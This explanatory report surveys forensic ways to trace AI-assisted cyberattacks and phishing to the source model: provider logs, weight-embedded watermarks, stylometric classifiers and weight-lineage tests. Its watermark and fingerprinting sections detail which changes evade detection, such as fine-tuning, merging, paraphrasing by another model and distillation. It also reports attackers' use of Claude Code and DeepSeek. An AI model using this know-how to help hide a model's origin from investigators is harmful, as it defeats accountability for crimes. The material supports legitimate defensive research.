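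"Non-cooperation" can also be too strong a word. Lee complains that Chinese AI companies do not report misuse, which is different from refusing a specific request with dates and account details. A state that wants to know whether DeepSeek would help has to ask, and a treaty could set out how to make the request and how soon the company must answer.

Such a treaty would recover evidence about attackers who use hosted services because they are cheap and easy. Some of these attackers would probably switch to private copies once they learned that DeepSeek was sharing its logs. Open weights therefore limit what cooperation can achieve, even where they did not cause the original loss of evidence. This may matter less for a hacker like the one in Zhuhai, who used a relay to reach Claude and Codex but made no effort to hide from DeepSeek.

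### Which models attackers choose

How much a log-sharing agreement could achieve depends partly on how often attackers use each kind of model. The most detailed figures come from closed providers, which mainly find misuse of their own services. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 80% had misused Claude Code, and 560 had used Claude to develop malware. The researchers picked accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample is not random even among Claude's users. Investigators cannot tell from it how many attackers used DeepSeek, or whether the banned users later moved to an open model.

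Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers the later period from December 2025 to August 2026, has the same limitation. All the hacking cases in it involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards. This suggests that attackers who use closed models do not always need the best one, so they may find it easier to switch to an open model that is some months behind.

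Security companies that do not sell models see attacks from a different position than model providers do, but they rarely see the prompts. TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) found AI in more stages of intrusions by state-aligned groups during the first half of 2026, with China-aligned groups using it to improve exploits and build malware. This is evidence that use is growing, but not that attackers prefer open or closed models. Google is both a model provider and a security company, so it sees some use of its competitors' products. For example, Google Cloud describes attackers experimenting with a Claude Code plug-in based on more than 85,000 past software flaws.

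The best evidence about which models attackers choose comes from attackers who exposed their own files. The Zhuhai hacker mostly used DeepSeek, while the four groups that CrowdStrike studied mostly used Claude. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) describes a campaign that used both. In June 2026 the security firm Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong with stolen source code, attack scripts and operator logs. The attackers had used Claude Code and DeepSeek-v4-pro to work out how to bypass defences, rework exploits and make phishing pages. They targeted governments in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan, as well as financial companies.

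When an attacker combines models in this way, investigators have another possible source of evidence. Even if DeepSeek shares nothing, Anthropic may have records of the part of the campaign that used Claude, with dates and targets that help explain the rest. To keep investigators from getting such records, an attacker has to avoid every provider that cooperates with them.

Leaks can also reveal prompts. Trend Micro used leaked conversations between an attacker and an AI agent to establish that the attacker had broken into six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. Sometimes the leak happens during the attack. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, Hunt.io's account of an intrusion at the Thai finance ministry, describes open directories that let the firm see the agent at work in July 2026. In both cases, investigators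 got some of what a provider log would have shown, but only because someone had failed to protect the files.

None of these sources gives the overall split between open and closed models. The known cases probably undercount private use of open-weight models, because closed providers cannot see it and a careful attacker will not leave the files on a public server. Security companies could improve the evidence by publishing the address an attacker's software sent its prompts to, as Unit 42 did. That one line in a settings file often shows whether the model ran on the attacker's own machine or on a service that may still have the log.

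## Whether a watermark can survive in downloadable weights

A sampling-time watermark disappears when the user controls the sampling software. With ordinary software, the phishing letter that had 90 green tokens out of 200 would have about 50, the number expected by chance. A thief who steals a closed model's weights escapes the watermark in the same way. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) addresses this problem.

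The two main ways to build a watermark into a model's weights are to train the model to imitate a watermarked version of itself and to add secret noise to some of the weights.

### Training a model to write watermarked text

*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* introduced the first method, watermark distillation. The developer starts with two identical copies of a model, a teacher and a student. The teacher's weights stay fixed, and software adds the green-list bias to its scores as usual. The student has no such software, and training adjusts its weights until its plain probabilities match the teacher's biased ones. For a collection of texts D, the training minimises this loss:

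L(θ) = (1/|D|) Σ_x Σ_t KL( f(p₀(· | x_<t), x_<t, ξ) ‖ p_θ(· | x_<t) )

Here p₀ is the teacher, p_θ is the student with weights θ, x_<t is the text before position t, ξ is the secret key, and f is the rule that adds the bias. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match.

In the earlier example, a bias of δ = 2 lifted the green tokens' share of the probability from 0.25 to 0.71. An untrained student is still at 0.25, so that position adds

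0.71 × ln(0.71/0.25) + 0.29 × ln(0.29/0.75) ≈ 0.47

to the loss, and training can bring that down only by giving green tokens more probability. The green list changes with the previous token, so the student has to learn a different set of preferences after each one. The developer then releases the student, keeps the key, and tests suspect texts by counting green tokens as before.

This worked on Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights. For the stronger watermarks, the median text had a p-value below 0.0001. Fainter watermarks, which distort the text less, took more training to learn. Complicated rules are also hard to learn. When the green list depended on the previous two tokens instead of one, *OpenMarkX* found that the learned watermark separated marked from unmarked text barely better than chance.

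### Adding secret noise to the weights

*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) adds a watermark without the training. The developer draws a long list of small random numbers from a bell curve with standard deviation σ and adds them to the weights in one part of one layer. The list, ξ, is the secret key. The model writes about as well as before, but the noise slightly changes how likely it is to choose each word.

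To test a text y written in answer to a prompt x, the key holder works out the direction in which those weights would have to move to make the text more probable. This direction is the gradient, written ∇ log p_θ(y | x). The test then measures how closely the secret noise points the same way:

ψ = ⟨ξ, ∇ log p_θ(y | x)⟩ / (σ ‖∇ log p_θ(y | x)‖)

The numerator multiplies each number in the noise by the matching number in the gradient and adds the results. The denominator rescales the total. If the text didn't come from the watermarked model, the noise is unrelated to it, and ψ follows a standard bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 5% of such texts score above 1.64, and about 1% score above 2.33. Text from the watermarked model tends to score higher, since the noise made that kind of text more likely.

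This test would suit expert testimony because its false-positive rate is exact whether a person or another model wrote the text. However, the formula includes the prompt, which an investigator who has only a phishing letter does not know. A wrong guess would not raise the false-positive rate, but it could hide the watermark. The false-positive rate is also an average over all the keys the developer might have drawn. A released model has only one key, so the test could wrongly flag many similar innocent texts together.

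### How the watermarks held up in 2025

Work on image generators had already shown how fragile such watermarks can be. In 2023 researchers at Meta and Inria published Stable Signature, which retrained the last stage of an image generator so that every picture it produced carried a hidden signature. A year later, other researchers showed that training the same stage further could remove the signature with little visible harm to the pictures.

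Gloaguen and colleagues ran the first systematic durability tests on text watermarks in February 2025. They watermarked Llama-2-7B in several ways, changed each version as ordinary users might, and had it write 100 continuations of news articles, each 200 tokens long. They set the detectors to a false-positive rate of 5%. Before any changes, the detectors for the distilled green-list watermark and for GaussMark each caught 99% of the watermarked texts.

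Compressing the model did little damage to either watermark. After quantization to four bits per weight, detection stayed at 98 to 99% for the distilled watermark and 95 to 97% for GaussMark. After pruning set half the weights to zero, detection was still at least 98% and 91%, respectively. Both techniques are designed to preserve the model's behaviour, which includes the watermark.

Merging reduced detection more. Gloaguen and colleagues merged each watermarked model with the unmarked original in different proportions. With 30% of the original, each test still caught 82% of texts. At an even mix, detection was 50% for the distilled watermark and 68% for GaussMark, and with 70% of the original it was 17% and 33%. Merging with the unmarked original is harsher than most merging in practice, because people who download a watermarked model would normally merge it with other versions of the same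 release.

The watermarks did worst under fine-tuning of all the weights on general web text:

| Fine-tuning on general web text | Distilled watermark | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

500 steps cover about 8 million tokens, or roughly 60 novels, based on the batch sizes that Gloaguen and colleagues give. With 100 texts per test, the 22% could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 31%, so GaussMark's small lead at the end may be due to chance, but the fall from 99% is far too large to be. Training a low-rank adapter did less damage, though detection of the distilled watermark still fell to 52% after 2,500 steps. Detection of a third method, Unremovable, fell to 23% after 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning.

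The users in these tests were not trying to remove the watermark. Fine-tuning teaches a model to write like its new training text, which people wrote without a green list. *OpenMarkX* tested this explanation by fine-tuning a watermarked model on ordinary text and on watermarked text. The watermark survived only when the new text was also watermarked.

Fine-tuning on mathematics problems did less damage to the watermarks in continuations of news articles. After 2,500 steps on all the weights, the tests caught 55% of texts with the distilled watermark and 66% with GaussMark, and with an adapter they caught 99% and 96%. But when Gloaguen and colleagues tested the models' answers to mathematics questions, none of the watermarks held up. They note that earlier work had overlooked this kind of test, and cite *WAPITI* (2024), which proposes a watermark for models that are already fine-tuned. A criminal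 who fine-tunes a model on phishing letters would probably weaken the watermark most in phishing letters, the texts an investigator would need to trace.

Gloaguen and colleagues also tried to fix the watermark more firmly by training it in for longer. They used GPT-2, an old and much smaller model, and made three versions:

- One learned the watermark from the very start of its training, over about 9 billion tokens.
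- One was already trained and then learned the watermark over the same number of tokens.
- One was already trained and learned the watermark in the standard way, over about 40 million tokens.

After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, detection was 79%, 84% and 73% respectively, again at a 5% false-positive rate. After fine-tuning on mathematics, it was 96%, 91% and 66%. Longer training helped, especially against specialised fine-tuning, perhaps because the first version had never learned to write without the watermark. But the benefit soon levelled off. In a further experiment, a model that had learned the watermark over somewhat more than a billion tokens kept it better than models trained for longer. The researchers doubt the approach is practical for large models, where it would be expensive, and they do not know whether the GPT-2 results would apply to them.

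### What a weak detection is worth as evidence

A detection rate of 22% sounds as though it might still be useful about one time in five. At a false-positive rate of 5%, though, a positive result on one letter says very little. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 1% chance that a phishing letter came from the fine-tuned model. Out of 10,000 such letters, 100 would come from the model and the test would flag 22 of them. It would also wrongly flag 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 letters. The chance that a flagged letter really came from the model is therefore

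22 / (22 + 495) ≈ 4%

The test has raised a 1% suspicion to 4%. A negative result is even less informative, as it lowers the 1% to about 0.8%.

Much of the problem is the 5% false-positive rate. Even with the unmodified model and its 99% detection rate, a flagged letter would raise the investigator's estimate to only about 17%. Gloaguen and colleagues think 5% is too high for practical use, but they chose it partly because the watermarks were too weak for stricter tests to be informative.

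A watermark that is nearly worthless on one letter could still help an investigator who has many texts from one source to identify the model behind them. If a disinformation campaign consists of 50 articles by the fine-tuned model, the test should flag about 11 of them, compared with two or three if the articles came from elsewhere. Eleven flags would raise the same 1% suspicion to about 98%. This assumes that false positives occur independently, which may be wrong if all the articles share a subject or a style.

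### Watermarks built to last

Several teams have since tried to make watermarks more durable. In July 2026 a group at ETH Zurich that included Gloaguen published *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, which adds a merge to every training step of distillation. Each step temporarily mixes the student with the unmarked original in a random proportion, calculates the loss for the mixture, and then updates the student. The student's watermark therefore has to be strong enough to show up in the mixture.

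The researchers tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 500 texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. Before any changes, the detection rate was 98%, about the same as with standard distillation. They then fine-tuned one copy on mathematics and another on German, and merged the two equally. With one common merging method, the test detected 70% of the merged model's German texts, compared with 22% for standard distillation. For mathematics the figures were 53% and 8%, and for English 47% and 35%.

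The merged model's German texts were easier to detect than those of either copy that went into it, so merging restored some of the watermark lost in fine-tuning. The new method did not prevent that loss. After fine-tuning on German alone, detection fell to 34% for English and 17% for German, very close to the results for standard distillation. The watermark can fairly be called "durable against merging", but that durability does not extend to fine-tuning.

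*OpenStamp*, from August 2026, edits the weights directly. The edit gives the model 254 fixed green lists, and the meaning of the preceding text determines which list the model favours. A paraphrase therefore tends to lead to the same list as the original. To test a text, the developer calculates how much more likely it is under the released model than under the private, unmarked one.

On two seven-billion-weight models, Llama-2 and Mistral, this test detected almost every watermarked text at a 1% false positive rate, and quantization made no difference. When another AI model paraphrased the texts, the test still detected 91% for Llama and 79% for Mistral. Fine-tuning the models to follow instructions had almost no effect on detection in news articles, but in the kind of answers the models had just learned to give, detection fell to 70% for Llama and 45% for Mistral. Further training on web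 text steadily weakened the watermark, though less than it weakened the three older watermarks in the comparison. That experiment used adapters, so it was milder than the full fine-tuning that did the most damage in 2025. The OpenStamp experiments did not include merging.

OpenStamp's results on computer code, which is usually hard to watermark, may interest investigators most. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test detected 92% of Llama's Python samples and 84% of Mistral's, compared with 13% and 20% for the distilled watermark and 29% and 19% for GaussMark. The samples were source files from unmodified models, so the result would not help with compiled malware, but it might help with a script like the one Google's analysts examined.

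OpenStamp's false-positive rates warrant more caution than GaussMark's because they depend on a threshold that the researchers set using ordinary unmarked text, and the typical score of such text varies by source. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of news articles could flag a higher or lower share of another AI model's texts. Te Lintelo and colleagues deal with this by setting their threshold on unmarked text from four sources.

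The WoE watermark is designed for mixture-of-experts models, which many leading developers now build. These models contain many small networks, called experts, but use only a few for each token. WoE trains a few secret experts to prefer green tokens. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it uses three of 1,020 candidate experts. To test a text, the developer runs it through the watermarked model to see where those experts would have been active, then checks the tokens that follow for that preference. Across eight models, this test detected an average of 92.5% of watermarked texts at a 1% false positive rate.

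*OpenMarkX* includes another method, OpenMark, which adapts the green-token preferences to what the model can easily learn. OpenMark also trains the watermark to resist the kind of weight change most likely to erase it.

| Watermark | Unmodified model | Even merge with an unmarked model | After further training | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, tested by Gloaguen and colleagues | 99% | 50% | 22% (2,500 steps, web text) | 5% |
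| GaussMark, tested by Gloaguen and colleagues | 99% | 68% | 29% (2,500 steps, web text) | 5% |
| OpenMark | 92%, at 1% false positives | 57% | 37% (1,500 steps) | 5% |
| ETH Zurich's merge-resistant watermark | 98% | 45%, on a smaller Qwen model | 34% (German) or 36% (mathematics), tested on English | 1% |
| OpenStamp, on Llama | Almost 100% | Not tested | 100% on news, 70% on answers to instructions (adapter only) | 1% |
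| WoE | 92.5% on average | Not tested | 60–66% (1,000 steps) | 1% |

These figures can't be used to rank the watermarks, because the teams used different models, training texts and amounts of training. For example, the best older watermark in OpenMark's merging test reached only 34%, while two older ones did considerably better in Gloaguen and colleagues' test. *MarkTune* (2025) focuses on text quality rather than durability, and reports only that its new watermark fades no faster under fine-tuning than two others.

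Watermarking has progressed since February 2025, and quantization is no longer much of a worry, but fine-tuning still is. WoE's result after 1,000 steps is the most encouraging, and it would raise a 1% suspicion about a single letter to a little under 40%. That is a useful lead, but nobody has yet shown a watermark that stays reliable through long fine-tuning of all the weights on general text.

A positive test can also point to the wrong company. Te Lintelo and colleagues found that their test still flagged 79 to 81% of texts from a second model trained on a watermarked model's output. This helps a developer who suspects copying, but in a treaty dispute it means that a text with one company's watermark may come from a competitor's model. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* warned in 2023 that someone could deliberately imitate a watermark this way, and recommended against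 using watermarks to blame a particular model. Gloaguen and colleagues are less worried about forgery with open models, since anyone can download the real model and have it write something harmful.

### Models released without a watermark

Durability matters only if developers add a watermark. Adding one takes fairly little computing time and lowers performance slightly. The ETH Zurich team needed about six hours on eight graphics processors for a model with eight billion weights. Its watermark lowered the model's score on a test of school mathematics from 85% to 82%, and te Lintelo and colleagues report an average loss of only 0.4% in accuracy. But a developer gains little from helping investigators connect its model with crimes, so many developers may not bother unless a law or an agreement requires a watermark.

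Developers also cannot do much to watermark models they have already released. *OpenStamp* states that its method does not work for a model whose original weights are public, because anyone could compare them with the watermarked weights and isolate the watermark. OpenMark and WoE likewise assume that the developer keeps the unmarked version secret.

How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. An old model can write a good phishing letter, so a criminal who knows about watermarks can easily avoid them. An attacker who wants the best open model for finding and exploiting new software flaws has a reason to download the latest release, even with a watermark. But that attacker would often be producing code, which is the hardest output to test for a watermark. OpenStamp's results on Python suggest that detection in code may improve, at least when investigators recover the source code.

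The objection is weaker when the attacker is careless, as many are. Someone like the hacker in Zhuhai might well download a quantized version of the newest model, and a watermark would probably survive quantization. The bigger problem is that people often download models that others have already modified. Gloaguen and colleagues counted almost 200,000 edited models on Hugging Face, which had been downloaded more than 200 million times in total. A user might choose one because it is good at some task, without knowing that fine-tuning had removed the watermark.

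As long as unmarked and modified models remain in use, a negative watermark test cannot rule out any model family as the source of a text. A positive test could still be valuable, but running one requires the developer's secret key and, for several of these methods, its private weights. A company that refuses to share logs could also refuse to run the test, though it is easier to agree to because the company would be testing a text rather than handing over its customers' prompts. An agreement could also have developers deposit the detector with a neutral body before they release a model, so that investigators would not have to ask the company.

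## Whether a fine-tuned model still resembles its base in what it writes

When a phishing letter has no watermark and no company has a log of it, an investigator can still examine its wording. Naming the model that wrote it is hard, because the investigator has one sample and does not know the prompt. It is much easier to decide whether a model derives from a known base model if the investigator can question it, for instance through a website or on a seized computer. The investigator can then choose the prompts, send thousands of them and compare the answers with those of other models.

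### How a classifier learns a model's habits

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which model wrote a text. They gave several models the same prompts and collected 11,000 answers from each, using 10,000 per model for training and the rest for testing. The classifier starts from an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its wording and meaning. Training adjusts it until texts from different sources get clearly different numbers. With five chat models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, the classifier identified the source of 97.1% of the test answers, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

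To find out which features mattered, the researchers altered the texts and retrained the classifier each time. Shuffling the words of every answer lowered its accuracy only to 88.9%, so much of the evidence lies in which words a model uses and how often. For example, ChatGPT tended to use "certainly" and "overall", while Claude tended to use "according to" and used "the" and "and" less than the others. When a placeholder replaced every word, leaving only the layout, accuracy was still 73.1%. It was 91.4% after another model had paraphrased the answers, but an investigator could expect this only if they knew about the paraphrasing and could train the classifier on texts paraphrased in the same way.

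Changing the sampling code is enough to switch off a sampling-time watermark, but it hardly changes a model's style. When Sun and colleagues had one model write at five levels of randomness, a classifier identified the level correctly only 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

### When the text differs from the training examples

An investigator often needs only the model's family, since that identifies the developer. Families are also easier to tell apart than individual models. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), a classifier named the right family for 80.4% of texts and the right model for 49.6%. Newer models still seem to write in recognizable ways. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) tested political analysis that models wrote in assigned roles. It reports F1 scores of at least 0.945 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini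 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large. F1 scores count both misses and false attributions and have a maximum of 1.

Unlike an ordinary classifier, the detector that Ko and colleagues built adapts one language model separately to the texts of each family, then checks which version assigns the highest probability to the words of a new text. It also limits how much any single word can count. Among five families, it was right 99.7% of the time on familiar kinds of text. Accuracy fell only to 98.0% when new subject areas were combined with a new system prompt, which told the model to write as a patent specialist or a forum member. It fell to 84.3% on newer versions of the same models. A simple system prompt of this kind therefore does little to hide which family produced a text, but a detector needs frequent retraining as developers release new models.

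Most classifiers have to pick one of the model families in their training data, so they mislabel text from any other family. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, their classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's texts to ChatGPT. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* added an "unknown" category, which worked well, but it consisted of texts by Qwen and Llama, so the result is weak evidence that a classifier would recognise some other model as unfamiliar. No one can collect samples from every modified model on Hugging Face, so an investigator has to hope that a modified model still writes like its base.

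Editing also removes evidence. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* tested a classifier that had to choose among eight families, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time:

| Text the classifier received | Right family |
|---|---|
| Full answer as written | 81% |
| Answer without its first and last words, formatting, capitals or punctuation | 67% |
| Answer paraphrased by another model | 72% |
| Answer paraphrased, then stripped in the same way | 56% |
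| 50 words of a paraphrased and stripped answer | 22–27% |
| Rewrite of a passage supplied in the prompt | 36% |

The last row may matter most for phishing, because an attacker can paste in a genuine company email and ask for a better version. The email then determines much of what the model writes. On such rewrites, the classifier correctly identified Claude Haiku 4.5 in 75% of cases, but DeepSeek's model in only 15% and Qwen in 12.5%, about the rate expected from guessing. Each figure comes from only 40 prompts, so the exact values are uncertain. Ko and colleagues found a similar weakness when models revised or continued text by people. Their detector identified the correct model out of seven open-weight models 42% of the time, compared with more than 99% for news articles that the models wrote themselves.

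Earlier text by another model can also make a model's output harder to trace. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) found that a model that continues another model's conversation picks up the first one's style. When DeepSeek took over from Claude Sonnet, a classifier's detection of the substitute fell from 0.97 to 0.72. Retraining the classifier on such conversations helped only with substitutes it had already seen. If an attacker uses Claude Code and DeepSeek together, as in the campaign Hunt.io found, DeepSeek's text might therefore read partly like Claude's.

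Classifiers also do worse on languages they weren't trained on. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, a classifier trained on Persian was right about Persian texts 86% of the time, but one trained on English was right only 35% of the time. *MultiGhostBench* (2026), which tests longer texts, also found that attribution weakens with new subjects, authors and languages, and that Chinese was the hardest language to transfer to. An investigator would want training samples in the language of the letter.

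### Testing a model that can answer questions

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that an investigator can run by querying a suspect model, without access to its weights. The test relies on the observation that most people who adapt a model change it only a little, because large changes cost nearly as much as training a new one.

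Call the suspect model g and a possible parent f. The tester takes T short, unfinished sentences, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", and asks both models for the most likely next token. The sentences have to leave the next word open, since almost any model would complete a famous quotation correctly. The similarity of the two models is the share of prompts on which they agree:

μ = (prompts on which f and g give the same next token) / T

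This share means little by itself, because unrelated models also agree quite often. Among the smaller base models in the study, two models agreed on about 33% of prompts on average, and two sizes of GPT-2 agreed on 64%. The tester therefore also measures how often g agrees with a set of control models that are not its ancestors. The suspected parent has to agree with g more often than every control model does, by more than chance would explain.

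Suppose that the investigator uses 3,000 prompts and ten base models. The suspect agrees with Llama on 55% of the prompts, with the next closest model on 50%, and with the other eight less often. For each comparison, the null hypothesis is that Llama is no more similar to the suspect than the other model is. The usual z-test for two proportions, with p as the average of the two shares, gives

z = (0.55 − 0.50) / √(2p(1 − p)/T) = 0.05 / √(2 × 0.525 × 0.475 / 3,000) ≈ 3.9

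If Llama were no more similar than its closest rival, a gap this large would occur about 5 times in 100,000. Because making nine comparisons raises the risk of a false positive, the Holm–Bonferroni method sorts the nine p-values and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/9, the next below 0.05/8, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The test names Llama as the parent only if all nine meet their limits, which they do here. With 500 prompts, the same five-point lead would give z ≈ 1.6 and a p-value of about 0.057, so the test would name no parent.

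Nikolić and colleagues tested this method on more than 600 Hugging Face models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the parents it identified were correct (precision), and it found the parents of 80–90% of the derived models (recall). Results were similar with 500 prompts chosen because the candidate models disagreed on them.

On the smaller models, going from 1,000 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 68% to 77% but lowered precision from 94% to 92%. With more prompts, smaller similarities become statistically significant, and some of these have causes other than descent, such as training on the same text. A 5% significance level doesn't limit these errors because it only limits the risk of mistaking chance for similarity.

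The choice of controls is therefore critical, because a coding model will look closely related to any other coding model if the controls are all general-purpose. With four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the more varied group of small ones. Precision was close to 100% when the testers named a suspected parent in advance, but the false suspects in that experiment were random models, and a real investigator would be more likely to suspect a lookalike.

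The benchmark may also have been somewhat easier than a real case. The researchers identified some parent–child pairs by their similar weights, which may have favoured lightly modified models. Their hardware limited them to small models, while recent attackers have used far larger ones.

A positive result would show where the suspect model came from, but not that it wrote the phishing letter. If the investigator also recovers the prompt, Tian's method might help connect the model to the letter. It has the candidate model answer the same conversation several times and checks whether the disputed reply fits among those answers. Tian designed it to catch companies that secretly substitute a cheaper model. After four replies, it caught 81% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 5.6% of sessions without one. The answers must come from the same conversation, because probes calibrated on fresh conversations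 had false-positive rates of up to 100% in long ones.

### How distillation confuses both tasks

Sun and colleagues measured how far distillation can change a model's style. They fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier could tell the two models' texts apart 96.5% of the time before fine-tuning and 59.8% of the time afterwards, with chance at 50%. They also fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's. A classifier could distinguish these two copies 98.9% of the time, although both came from the same base.

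Ko and colleagues' detector relied on the same effect to identify the teachers of six distilled models, attributing between 63% and 94% of each student's texts to the right teacher. It attributed most of the texts from two students of GPT to GPT, even though one was built on Qwen and the other on Llama. However, the detector could choose only among GPT, Claude and Gemini, so the experiment cannot show whether some trace of the base model remained.

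The same detector attributed about 85% of GLM 5.2's texts to Claude and 91% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to GPT. Ko and colleagues do not assume that either model learned from Claude's or GPT's output. Desai and colleagues also saw GLM-5.3's texts mistaken for Claude's.

A student's writing still differs from its teacher's. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* tested three teacher-student pairs, and a classifier trained on samples from both models could tell them apart between 75% and nearly 100% of the time. Distillation is enough to mislead a detector that wasn't trained on the student's texts, but an investigator who suspects a particular student can collect its texts and retrain the detector.

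Distillation could also cause false positives in the next-token test, because a student model may predict the same next words as its teacher. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that independent models with similar training data can cause false positives, but they do not measure how often distilled models do. They list DistilGPT2, a distilled version of GPT-2, as a separate base model. If a lab trained its own model on Claude's answers, the test might wrongly identify Claude as that model's parent. Comparing the weights, where the investigator can get them, would help avoid this mistake.

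### How much fine-tuning hides

Light fine-tuning changes a model's general writing only a little. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* trained low-rank adapters on 1,200 mathematics problems and applied them at strengths from 5% to 100%. Classifiers that each used one type of feature distinguished the modified model's texts from the base's with an average accuracy of 58–60% for Llama and 68–70% for Qwen, where chance is 50%. The difference grew with the strength of the adapter. The test prompts were mostly general, so the change may be larger in the kind of text that the fine-tuning covered, as with watermarks.

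Models published on Hugging Face have often had more training than this, but most still resemble their parents. In the study by Nikolić and colleagues, the true parent was the closest candidate for 93% of the larger derived models and 89% of the smaller ones. Tests that use a model's internal activity may do better. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) matched all 76 of its modified models to the correct base family out of six.

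Heavy fine-tuning can make a model's writing easy to tell from its base's. Sun and colleagues could distinguish with 96.8% accuracy between the raw version of a Qwen model and the version its developer had trained to follow instructions. The second version can still be traced, because it has recognisable habits of its own and an investigator can download it for comparison. The experiment with ChatGPT dialogues is more worrying, because an investigator who had to say whether a text came from the modified Llama or the modified Gemma would have been wrong about 40% of the time, even with thousands of samples from both.

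After ordinary fine-tuning, a model is usually still recognisable if the investigator can question it. It may be almost unrecognisable from a single letter when the attacker has fine-tuned it on another model's writing. The evidence for cases between these two is weaker than it looks. Most experiments on prose measure whether a classifier can tell a modified model from its base, but an investigator needs to know whether a detector trained on the base would still attribute the modified model's text to that family rather than to any other.

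Nobody in these studies fine-tuned a model to hide where it came from. Nikolić and colleagues mention that someone could deliberately alter a model's answers to defeat their test, but leave that problem to others. The Qwen experiment suggests that imitating another model would not be difficult, since ordinary fine-tuning on that model's answers passed on its style. An attacker who only wants to disguise a letter can more easily ask a second model to paraphrase it.

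Evidence is also limited for short texts. Sun and colleagues found that a single token could identify a chat model about half the time, but this depends on stock openings such as "Certainly!", which a scammer would remove from a phishing letter. Accuracy levelled off at around 256 tokens. Ko and colleagues used texts of 90 to 220 words, about the length of a full email, so their results provide little evidence about a two-line text message.

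*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* describes a benchmark of 32,000 AI-written programs for testing whether a classifier can identify the source model. The fine-tuning and distillation experiments described here, however, used prose or the next word of an English sentence, so they don't show whether a model fine-tuned to write malware still writes code like its base, or whether any resemblance would remain after the code is compiled.

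## Proving that a seized model derives from a known base model

Suppose the police seize the phishing suspect's computer and find a language model under a meaningless file name. If the suspect never changed the model, examiners can identify it without statistics. They compute the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if even one digit of the file does, and compare it with the hashes of the published release and of the modified versions on Hugging Face.

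*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) points out that any fine-tuning, pruning or quantization by the suspect changes the model's hash. Examiners then need a lineage test, which measures whether two sets of weights are more alike than separately trained models would be.

### Why weights keep a record of their ancestry

Developers start a model's training from random numbers, and some traces of those numbers remain in the finished model. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, each of which combines the layer's inputs into one number and passes it on. The random starting numbers largely determine which unit performs which function. A second model trained on the same text from different random numbers may develop similar units, but they will be in different positions.

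Later training mostly leaves each unit's function in the same position. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) explains that training moves weights only in directions that reduce the model's errors, and moving a unit's function to another position would not change those errors. This argument is exact only under ideal conditions and does not quite hold for AdamW, a very common training method, so the paper also relies on experiments.

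In one experiment, researchers trained four small models using two sets of random starting weights and two collections of text. Models with the same starting weights were clearly related even when trained on different texts, while models with different starting weights showed no significant relationship even when trained on the same text. Such a test therefore detects shared weights, not shared training data. It would also link models from two developers who happened to start from identical random numbers, but that is a plausible excuse only if both used the same architecture and the same random-number software.

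### A test with a valid error rate

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turn this into a formal test. The null hypothesis is that the two models started from separate random numbers. The examiner does the following:

1. Measure how similar the seized weights are to the base model's, position by position.
2. Shuffle the base model's hidden units at random. Each unit keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights, so the shuffled model behaves exactly like the original.
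3. Measure the similarity again.
4. Repeat this T times and count the shuffled copies, k, that are at least as similar to the seized model as the original is.

The p-value is then

p = (1 + k) / (T + 1)

If the models have separate origins, the base model's real order is only one random order among many. Its similarity is equally likely to rank anywhere among all T + 1 values, so it ranks first with probability 1/(T + 1). With 999 reorderings, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. If four shuffled copies scored as high as the original, p would be 0.005. When the seized model really is a fine-tuned copy, the original order should score highest every time, because shuffling compares most units with the wrong partners.

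Zhu and colleagues ran only 99 reorderings, so their p-values could not go below 0.01. They also devised a faster version of the test without this limit. It pairs each hidden unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and measures how well the pairing follows the original order. For unrelated models the pairing is random, so a formula gives the probability of any level of agreement.

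The tests correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 7B. One of the models, Llemma, had received 750 billion tokens of further training, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2, yet its p-value in the faster test was still below 10⁻³⁰⁷. Comparing the models' outputs would have misled an examiner, because the next-word probabilities of CodeLlama, a descendant of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models did.

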